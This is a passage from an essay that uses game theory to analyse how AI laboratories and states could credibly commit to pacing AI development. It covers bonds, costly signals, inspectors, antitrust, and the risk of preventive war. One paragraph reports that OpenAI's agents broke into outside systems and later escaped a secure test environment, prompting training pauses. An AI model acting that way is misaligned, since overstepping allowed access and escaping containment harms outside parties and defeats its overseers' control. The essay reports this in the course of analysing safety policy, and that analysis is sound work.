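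A laboratory could do something similar with a bond. Suppose A deposits a sum worth b with a third party, and loses it if A races while B holds back. Cheating then yields 4 − b, so any bond above 1 removes the temptation. With a bond of 1.5, for example, a lone racer gets 2.5. If B posts the same bond, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the stag hunt, and their promises can start to help.

A laboratory could also cancel an order for chips or give a third party control over part of its computing cluster. But companies can often reverse such steps by renting chips elsewhere, and a laboratory that gives up too much can no longer respond if its rival cheats.

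Schelling noted that a threat doesn't have to be carried out if it works, whereas a promise has to be kept, whatever the sacrifice at the time. A rival should therefore ask how much a laboratory will have to give up when its promise falls due, as well as how sincere it sounds now.

### Signals that a bad-faith rival would not send

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states can prove good intentions through costly signals, which are gestures that a trustworthy state would make but an untrustworthy one would not. Even a large sacrifice fails as a signal if an untrustworthy state would make it too.

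Suppose A is either trustworthy, with the payoffs of the stag hunt, or greedy, with those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will hold back only if A first burns some money. If A is trustworthy, winning B's trust raises A's payoff from 2 to 3, so it will burn up to 1. If A is greedy, it can exploit B's trust to raise its payoff from 2 to 4, so it will burn up to 2 to appear trustworthy, more than a trustworthy A would.

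Restraint works better when it starts with only part of the stakes. Suppose A and B play two rounds, with some of the total payoffs at stake in the first and the rest in the second. Each thinks the other is 60 percent likely to be trustworthy, which is too low to justify restraint in a single round. Trustworthy players hold back in the first round, and do so again in the second only if the other player also held back in the first. The table shows the average payoffs for trustworthy and greedy players who expect greedy rivals to race from the start.

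| Share of stakes in round one | Trustworthy: hold back first | Trustworthy: race at once | Greedy: hold back first, then race | Greedy: race at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.52 | 2.03 | 3.06 | 2.12 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 2.15 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.27 | 1.94 | 3.08 |

When the first step is small, greedy players hold back too, because they lose little by waiting for the larger prize. When it is very large, even trustworthy players don't dare to hold back. When it is between about 46 and 55 percent, only trustworthy players hold back, so after one round everybody knows who is trustworthy. But in this example, no first step works if each player thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to be trustworthy.

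Schelling suggested dividing a bargain into many small instalments so that neither side ever risks much. Kydd's reasoning implies that a small instalment also proves little. A laboratory that delays a minor product by a week, for example, gives its rivals little evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead.

### Guilt and reputation

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve the same purpose as a bond. If someone's guilt at cheating a partner is worth 1.5, their payoff from cheating falls from 4 to 2.5. Other people can partly detect this tendency to feel guilt from a blush, a tone of voice or a history of small kindnesses, so honest people can find each other. Frank's account avoids the weak point in Gauthier's theory, because a player who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason to keep a bargain even after the other player has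 kept theirs.

A company can't show guilt by blushing, as a person can, but its employees may resign or speak out when it breaks its word. A company's reputation also affects whom it can hire. Amodei has said that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get the job. If candidates can easily fake such praise, it is no longer good evidence of their character.

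Reputation is also limited because a broken promise damages it only if people notice. Even a self-interested company would keep its promises in public, so a clean record is weaker evidence of how a company behaves when nobody can check.

### Conditional promises and how to check them

If A commits unconditionally to holding back in the prisoner's dilemma, B races and A gets 0. Suppose instead that A makes a binding commitment to copy whatever B does, and B then moves first. B now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it holds back without having to promise anything.

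The player who moves second needs the binding commitment. If B moves first and holds back, A could then get a payoff of 4 by racing. If A has made only a non-binding promise to hold back, B should expect A to break it, so B will race.

In the stag hunt, A can hold back first, where B can see it, and B then does best to hold back too. Chicken is harder, because a conditional commitment must stop A from racing if B holds back and also make A race if B races, even though A would then prefer to hold back and get 0 than race and get −1.

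If A promises to hold back once B has, and B promises to hold back once A has, both can race forever without breaking their word. Their promises need a common starting date, as in a treaty. Conditional promises are also harder to sustain with more players. If every laboratory promises to hold back only while all its rivals do, a single holdout releases the rest. For a laboratory with five rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to comply, the chance that its promise stays in force is about 59 percent.

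The sides also need to agree on what counts as a breach. Training a larger model might count, or letting current models do more of the research. A limit on public releases would not cover more powerful models that a company keeps for its own use. If each side decides for itself whether the other has cheated, a side that wants to race will find an excuse.

An inspector can help, even an imperfect one. Suppose A relies on an inspector who raises a false alarm with probability f when B holds back, and misses the breach with probability m when B races. A false alarm makes A race against a cautious B, who then gets 0. B's average payoffs are:

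holding back: 3(1 − f)

racing: 4m + 2(1 − m) = 2 + 2m

B does at least as well by holding back if 3f + 2m ≤ 1, where f is the chance that inspecting a cautious B raises a false alarm and m is the chance that an inspector misses a breach. An inspector who never raises a false alarm can miss half of all breaches before B gains by breaking its promise. If one in five inspections of a cautious B raises a false alarm, the inspector can miss at most one breach in five. False alarms weaken B's incentive to hold back more than missed breaches do, because they punish B for keeping its promise.

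Inspectors can count missiles from satellite images, but to monitor AI they would have to work inside the laboratories. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks, from outside, just like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

Law can replace some of the trust that promises require. A contract gives the other side a right to sue, and a regulation can bind every company in a country at once. Under securities law, a company that misleads investors about its plans takes a legal risk that it would not take by misleading readers of a blog post.

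### What the laboratories promised

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI made one of the earliest pledges to hold back. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

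OpenAI has pledged to stop competing with a rival it trusts if that rival gets close to advanced AI, and to help it instead. This gives the two a rule about who yields, which is what players in a game of chicken need, and removes some of the rival's reason to fear being overtaken. But OpenAI itself judges whether the rival shares its values and how close it is. Outsiders can see that OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google, but they can't show that the condition was ever met. If OpenAI broke the pledge, it would lose some reputation and perhaps some staff. The pledge doesn't limit the leader's speed, and OpenAI's help might even increase it.

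Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic called these commitments conditional, but the condition concerned its own models, so it would have had to pause even if every rival carried on.

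On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, for example, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and stronger models were available before longer studies ended. The company also said that politics had turned against regulation, and that a single firm might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that the highest standard of protection against model theft was not currently achievable.

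Competition was also part of the reasoning. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

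The payoff of 0 for holding back alone fits this worry, and the company adds that everyone else may lose too. Whether they would depends on how much the paused company could still do for safety and whether its absence would speed up the others. Every laboratory can also use this argument, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had ever required the company to pause, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

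Anthropic's promise left it a way to retreat, so in Schelling's terms the company never burned the bridge. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider in a personal capacity, notes that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The policy still had effects. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build stronger defences against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

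The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. This conditional commitment suits a prisoner's dilemma better than an unconditional one, but it depends on Anthropic being able to check its rivals. In June, a blogger at Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, had called an Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept". The company also publishes risk reports, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if it falls short of its plans. It describes its published safety goals as targets, not hard commitments.

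The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not promise to slow down, so they had no promise to break, and they made their personal comments in a private capacity. They did not all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. The statement is valuable because it showed rivals that the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publicly accepted that the industry might need to buy time.

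### Nine hours in September

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside each laboratory, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, then a series of possible agreements with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

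Only the first step came with an immediate promise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices and report incidents.

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m., Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m. But the three had agreed to different things. Altman promised to match the access for evaluators and said that progress should be slower than it could be, though still rapid. Musk named no policy, and Outlook India judged that neither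 he nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis said that the details still needed work.

A promise to give evaluators access is unusual because the evaluators would notice a breach themselves. If a company locked them out of a project, they could say so, unless their contract prevented it. A company that grants access gives up some secrecy but does not hand the race to a rival, so a laboratory can offer it first without ending up with a payoff of 0. Access does not limit the speed of development, but it could supply the checks that a later limit would need.

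The evaluators' independence also matters. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that such audits would remain voluntary and company-controlled until the companies settled on their measures and published them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has indirect ties to Anthropic through one of its funders, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Companies pay their financial auditors too, so a paid inspector is not necessarily a bad one. But an inspector who fears losing the contract may miss more breaches, which gives rivals reason to trust its reports less.

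### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six executives joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

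1. Internal controls on models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and preventing models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

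The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the companies as saying that turning the measures into law may make sense over time, but that each company is committed to them regardless.

The agreement is not legally enforceable. The Hindustan Times reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and other executives attended without signing. The agreement is a moral commitment only if its signatories would keep it even when they would gain by breaking it, whatever a president calls it.

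A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment and possibly an angry president, but no penalty under the accord. Its auditor and board committee would be the first to know, and outsiders might learn of the breach only if the auditor or committee spoke up or an accident happened. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so two companies could comply fully with the accord and still race. Good controls might slow them a little, since they would have to fix the problems the controls uncover.

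### Antitrust law

Rivals who go further and agree to slow down may run into antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal in themselves, and that a safety argument is unlikely to make them legal. Courts judge other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A joint promise to slow down could fall into the first group. Companies would face much less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable.

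In the race game, a company can legally commit to slow down alone, but it gets 0 if its rival races. An agreement to slow down together gets each company 3, but it may be illegal. If the expected legal cost of an agreement is L for each company, mutual restraint is worth 3 − L, and the companies do better to race once L exceeds 1.

Amodei saw the difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Six days after his essay, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the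 plaintiffs also cite the July statement as a sign of earlier coordination. Public signals that help players in a stag hunt trust each other may therefore be used as evidence against them in court.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

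Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for cooperation on AI safety, but thought that guidance from the authorities would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was also sceptical, saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, likewise argues that there is more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

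These experts' view on sharing technical warnings is well supported. In 2014 the authorities said that companies could generally exchange information about cyber threats, and a laboratory could share a newly discovered weakness in its models in much the same way. An agreement about the pace of development is different because it affects what the companies sell and when. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published by aicentral, reports that the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. Even new guidelines would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

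The suspicion behind antitrust law also bears on whether the promises are believable. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful laboratories from one country agree on the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. If a joint slowdown would protect the leading companies from newcomers, a company that cared only about profit would sign up as readily as a conscientious one. Rivals and the public could then learn very little about a company's motives from its signature.

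### What the signatories have done since

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their proposal was an attempt to capture the regulators or an election-season trick. His challenge is a fair test of whether the companies will send a costly signal, and they have passed parts of it.

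OpenAI paused some training and its work on the Astra model after its agents broke into outside systems in July. In late September, Fortune reported that the company was pausing training a second time because agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Altman also said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI probably gave something up by making these decisions. But the pauses followed accidents, and a purely self-interested company might also have stopped to fix its systems. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI is willing to hold back when everything is going well.

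Both companies let evaluators in, but by December they had not delivered everything they promised. thezvi writes that the laboratories still did not give evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Meanwhile, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

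Anthropic went furthest in limiting its own speed. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Neither step depended on what its rivals did.

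The blogger at Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders could verify the delay, since Anthropic supplied both the old date and the new one and decides for itself when the safety work is done. The blogger accepts that there was probably some delay, because the company had disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is hard to tell what investors thought of the delay.

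Anthropic's minimum delay of six weeks matters in a fast-moving industry, but it is not long. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states. If 80,000 Hours is right that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, the delay would use up roughly a fifth of that lead.

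## Bargaining: why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

A laboratory or state that slows down gives up part of its lead and will want something in return. So far the rivals have mostly chosen between holding back and racing, but they can also bargain over who holds back, by how much, and what the other side gives in exchange. In the race game, two racers get 2 each and two cautious players get 6 between them, so any deal that splits the 6 and leaves each with more than 2 is better for both than racing. Political scientists who ask why rivals miss such deals have mostly studied war.

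### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments fight at all. War harms both sides whoever wins, so they would do better to agree on the likely result in advance. Even if each government expected to gain from fighting, an explanation of the war must also show why they could not find a settlement that gave both of them more.

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as control over how the world uses advanced AI. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, A gets p − a from war and B gets 1 − p − b. If they settle and A takes a share x, A prefers peace when x is more than p − a, and B prefers it when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b. Both therefore prefer peace for any x that satisfies

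p − a < x < p + b

This is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, so it exists whenever war costs anything. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even chances. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

An imbalance of power shifts the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but does not eliminate it. A side with a 90 percent chance of winning can demand more, but its weaker rival still does better by conceding than by fighting.

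In this calculation, the losses from fighting are relative to the value of the prize. A government that thinks AI will permanently settle the balance of power will give the same number of casualties less weight, which narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. If "fighting" means an all-out race that could harm both sides, fear of a shared disaster widens that range.

Fearon gave three reasons why rational rivals might fail to settle: they hide their strength, they cannot trust each other to keep the deal, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

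### Hidden strength

If both players in the $100 dispute are sure of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. Fearon argued that rational governments with the same information should make the same estimate of who would win, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. That government could share what it knows, but it would also have a reason to exaggerate, so its rival has little reason to believe it.

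Proving one's strength to a rival can also be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but they could not have convinced the Russians of its strength without revealing how they planned to win.

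Uncertainty can make it rational to risk war. Suppose B makes A a single offer, which A must accept or fight over, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. B does not know whether A has a powerful secret AI system. With the system, A would win with probability 0.7 and will accept no less than 0.6. Without it, A would win with probability 0.3 and will settle for 0.2. If B offers 0.6, A accepts in either case and B keeps 0.4. If B offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when A lacks the system, but expects only 0.2 from the war that follows when A has it. The low offer is better for B on average as long as the chance that A has the system is below 2/3, so at 60 percent B would make the low offer and accept a 60 percent risk of war.

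Rivals can hide a lot about their AI, since outsiders cannot see what a data centre is running. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, expects the problem to grow if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. Rivals could disagree about their relative strength even if they had test results. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between AI systems and people, and points out that nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. States that rely on AI weapons would have the same difficulty estimating their chances against each other.

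More openness would therefore help, but Delaney warns that a country may become more frightened when it learns how far ahead its rival is.

### A prize that only one side can have

Some prizes seem to allow only one winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as a contest for such a prize, in which the winner dominates in every domain and second place is worth almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would allow such complete domination.

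Fearon thought rivals could divide most prizes if they wanted to, by paying each other, linking one dispute to another, taking turns or drawing lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in principle have taken turns ruling, but custom and domestic politics made that unthinkable.

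*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that even if the prize can't be divided, a lottery with the same odds as the war would give both sides the same chances without the destruction. Clifton suggests that they could draw the winner from a war simulator that both trust. But the loser must then accept the result. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and B has a 0.3 chance of winning a real war but would lose 0.1 from the war's destruction. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by honouring the result and can expect 0.2 by fighting, so it prefers to fight. A coin toss works in chicken because the loser prefers to yield. Powell concluded that the real obstacle is a commitment problem, meaning that a deal good for both sides fails because one side would later have reason to break it.

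Two states could, for example, draw lots for the right to build the first superintelligent system, but the loser would have to stand by while the winner built it. They might do better to divide control of the system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several proposals for a joint international laboratory, where members could share the results of one project instead of competing to finish first.

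### When power is about to shift

Commitment problems are most severe when one side is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war keeps it from then on. B would win a war now with probability 0.7, but A is getting stronger. A war in either period lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. In each period A makes an offer, and B must accept it or fight.

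If B fights at once, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period, A will offer only enough to stop B from fighting then.

| B's chance of winning in period two | A's offer in period two | Most B can get from peace | B's value for war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

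B keeps the peace if its chance will fall to 0.5, and fights if it will fall to 0.2.

War now is worth 0.5 to A, so the two sides get 1.8 between them instead of 2. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 0.7 of the prize in each period, for totals of 1.4 to B and 0.6 to A. But if B's chance of winning has fallen to 0.2 by the second period, A can cut B's share from 0.7 to 0.1, and B will have to accept it. B can foresee this, so it fights, even though neither side has hidden anything and neither likes war. Fearon stressed that a declining state in this position attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked.

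The result depends partly on who makes the offers. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell works with a rising side that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, as A does here. If B could make the final offer in period two instead, it could get 0.3 even with a 0.2 chance of winning, because A would get only 0.7 from war. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to B, the same as war. A treaty that guaranteed the weaker side a say in later negotiations could therefore help, if the stronger side respected it. But Powell's general result is that a large, rapid shift leads to war whoever makes the offers. In this example, that happens if B's chance of winning falls below 0.2.

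A first-strike advantage has a similar effect, because a side that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the opportunity to strike first. If A's chance of winning is more than a + b higher when it attacks than when it is attacked, every possible settlement leaves at least one side tempted to strike. With costs of 0.1 each, this happens when the difference exceeds 0.2. AI tools that helped attackers much more than defenders could make peace harder in this way.

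The theory has some historical support. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thought this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

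### A rival about to gain decisive AI

Delaney thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence has a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it ignore any treaty it had signed. A reader of the essay who had also studied the question put the chance below 10 percent, mainly because a rival's nuclear forces would be so hard to disable. The rival's government has to make its own estimate and may act on a mistaken one.

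If the pessimists are right, the stakes are much larger than in the two-period example. Suppose B's chance of winning will fall to zero after the first period, and everything after that period is worth 10. War now is worth 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 to B before costs, and peace is worth at most 1. B will fight unless war costs it more than 6.7, which is about 60 percent of everything at stake. The cost needed to deter B is much lower if an attack is unlikely to succeed. If an attack has only a 10 percent chance of stopping A's programme, war is worth 1.1 before costs, and any cost above 0.1 is enough to deter B.

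*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China and the United States are unlikely to go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and that leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such dismissal would make war less likely, but it is harder to count on now that an American president has signed an accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title. The article acknowledges that a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

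Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider preventive war unlikely, but they find it more likely that a state would attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A possible reason is that a state that gets AGI first is in B's position in the two-period example, strong for now but about to lose its advantage as others catch up.

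Laboratories in the same country have an easier problem than Washington and Beijing, because courts can enforce contracts between companies but no court could enforce a bargain between the two governments. If antitrust law allowed it, a company that expects to fall behind could agree to slow down in return for shares in the leader.

### Slowing the shift

Peace is easier to keep when power shifts slowly. Suppose there are now three periods. If B's chance of winning drops from 0.7 straight to 0.2 in the second period, war at the start is worth 2.0 to B and peace at most 1.3. If it drops to 0.58 in the second period and reaches 0.2 only in the third, A can prevent war by giving B 0.94 of the first prize, 0.96 of the second and 0.1 of the third. B then gets 2.0 in total, as much as from war, and A gets 1.0 instead of the 0.8 it could expect from fighting. B's chance of winning falls by the same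 amount overall, but with the slower shift B receives most of its compensation while it is still strong enough to insist on it.

Pacing AI development could therefore reduce the risk of war as well as of accidents. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities for this reason, though the recommendation concerns relations between people and AI systems. A cap would be especially useful if capabilities tended to jump suddenly, because the two sides could not then plan a gradual series of concessions. But the leader gives up some of its future power by accepting a cap, and the other side must be able to verify that it has done so.

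### Sharing the benefits

A rising power can also offer its rival a share of what it will gain. In the two-period example with a fall to 0.2, A needs to guarantee B 0.3 of the second prize, which would still leave A with 0.7.

In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed a Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became a substantial share of the world's output. A company gives up little by signing early, since it probably won't make such profits. But the clause would spread the money widely without guaranteeing any particular rival a share, and a foreign government would have to trust the winning country's courts to enforce it.

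Other proposals involve states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade countries behind the frontier to join an agreement, and that leading countries might see sharing as a way to expand in the world market. These economic benefits are a good reason to sign for a country with no chance of winning the race, but a weaker one for China or the United States, either of which may care more about its security than about extra income.

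The leader can stop sharing money or medicines whenever it likes, whereas sharing chips or advanced models makes its rival more powerful and so less dependent on the leader's goodwill. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive for preventive war. But a state that receives chips can use them to race, and sharing powerful models may spread dangerous capabilities.

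Giving away a source of power can create a commitment problem of its own. In 1939, Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Powell found that rivals can usually bargain peacefully over sources of power if each concession changes the balance only a little. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a single concession would make fighting certain only if it changed the chance of winning by at least a quarter. Many small shipments of chips would therefore be safer than one large one.

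### Handing over assets, and whether anyone would believe it

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use an AI lead to threaten their survival. One of its more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

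In the two-period example, A gains 0.2 by cutting B's promised share from 0.3 to 0.1, so it will keep its promise if breaking it would mean losing chips worth more than 0.2. The chips must still be worth that much when A has the chance to break its promise. If AI makes a country vastly richer, a deposit that looks enormous today may later seem trivial. The country might also take its chips back by force, though it would have to move against its rival and the host at once. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

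They find that burning money also fails as a signal here, because an aggressive state would burn it as readily as a peaceful one.

In *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, Fuerst (2010) reaches the same conclusion about wasted money but is more hopeful about public promises and limits on a state's own power. Fuerst argues that theorists exaggerate the danger of power shifts because they neglect how much rising states do to reassure their rivals. Between 1949 and 1955, West Germany pursued reassurance through European institutions, and France accepted its limited rearmament. Egypt, by contrast, did not reassure Israel in the years before 1956, when Israel attacked.

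These cases show that deals can survive a shift in power. But West Germany was recovering gradually, with allied troops on its soil, so it had good reason to care what its neighbours thought. Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive advantage in AI might have no such reason.

But B does not need to be certain that A will keep its promise. Suppose A promises B 0.4 of the second prize, and B thinks A will keep the promise with probability r and otherwise offer 0.1. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.4r + 0.1(1 − r) = 1.1 + 0.3r, which is at least 1.3 if r is 2/3 or more. Patell and Guest similarly argue that adversaries may doubt that decisive AI is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it, and that each doubt reduces the reassurance they need.

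A real moral commitment could supply some of that reassurance. If A's leaders would keep their word on principle, they need no deposit to hold them to it. But B has to judge the leaders who will be in office after the shift, and power may change even the current leaders. If the promise has to outlast two governments, and B thinks each is 80 percent likely to keep it, r is only 0.64, which is too low to keep B from fighting.

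Delaney suggests building the commitment into the AI, so that it would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their systems to behave. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify that the known systems had this limit and that no secret systems lacked it.

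### Fairness, and who gains from it

When many settlements are better than war, the sides still have to choose one, and each will push for the end of the range that favours it. A shared idea of fairness can help. In 1950, John Nash proposed the settlement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Here, that means choosing x to maximise

(x − p + a)(p + b − x)

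The product is largest in the middle of the range, at x = p + (b − a)/2. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, A gets 0.7. If war would instead reduce B's payoff by 0.3, A gets 0.8. The Nash bargaining solution gives less to the side that war would hurt more, even though it formally treats the two sides alike.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite ran into the same difficulty in a 1954 lecture about two neighbours, Luke and Matthew. Luke plays the piano, Matthew plays the trumpet, and each can hear the other through the wall. Luke would rather have silence than both of them playing, but Matthew prefers the noise to silence. This gives Matthew the stronger threat, so Braithwaite concluded that he should play on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. John Rawls objected that dividing things according to "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

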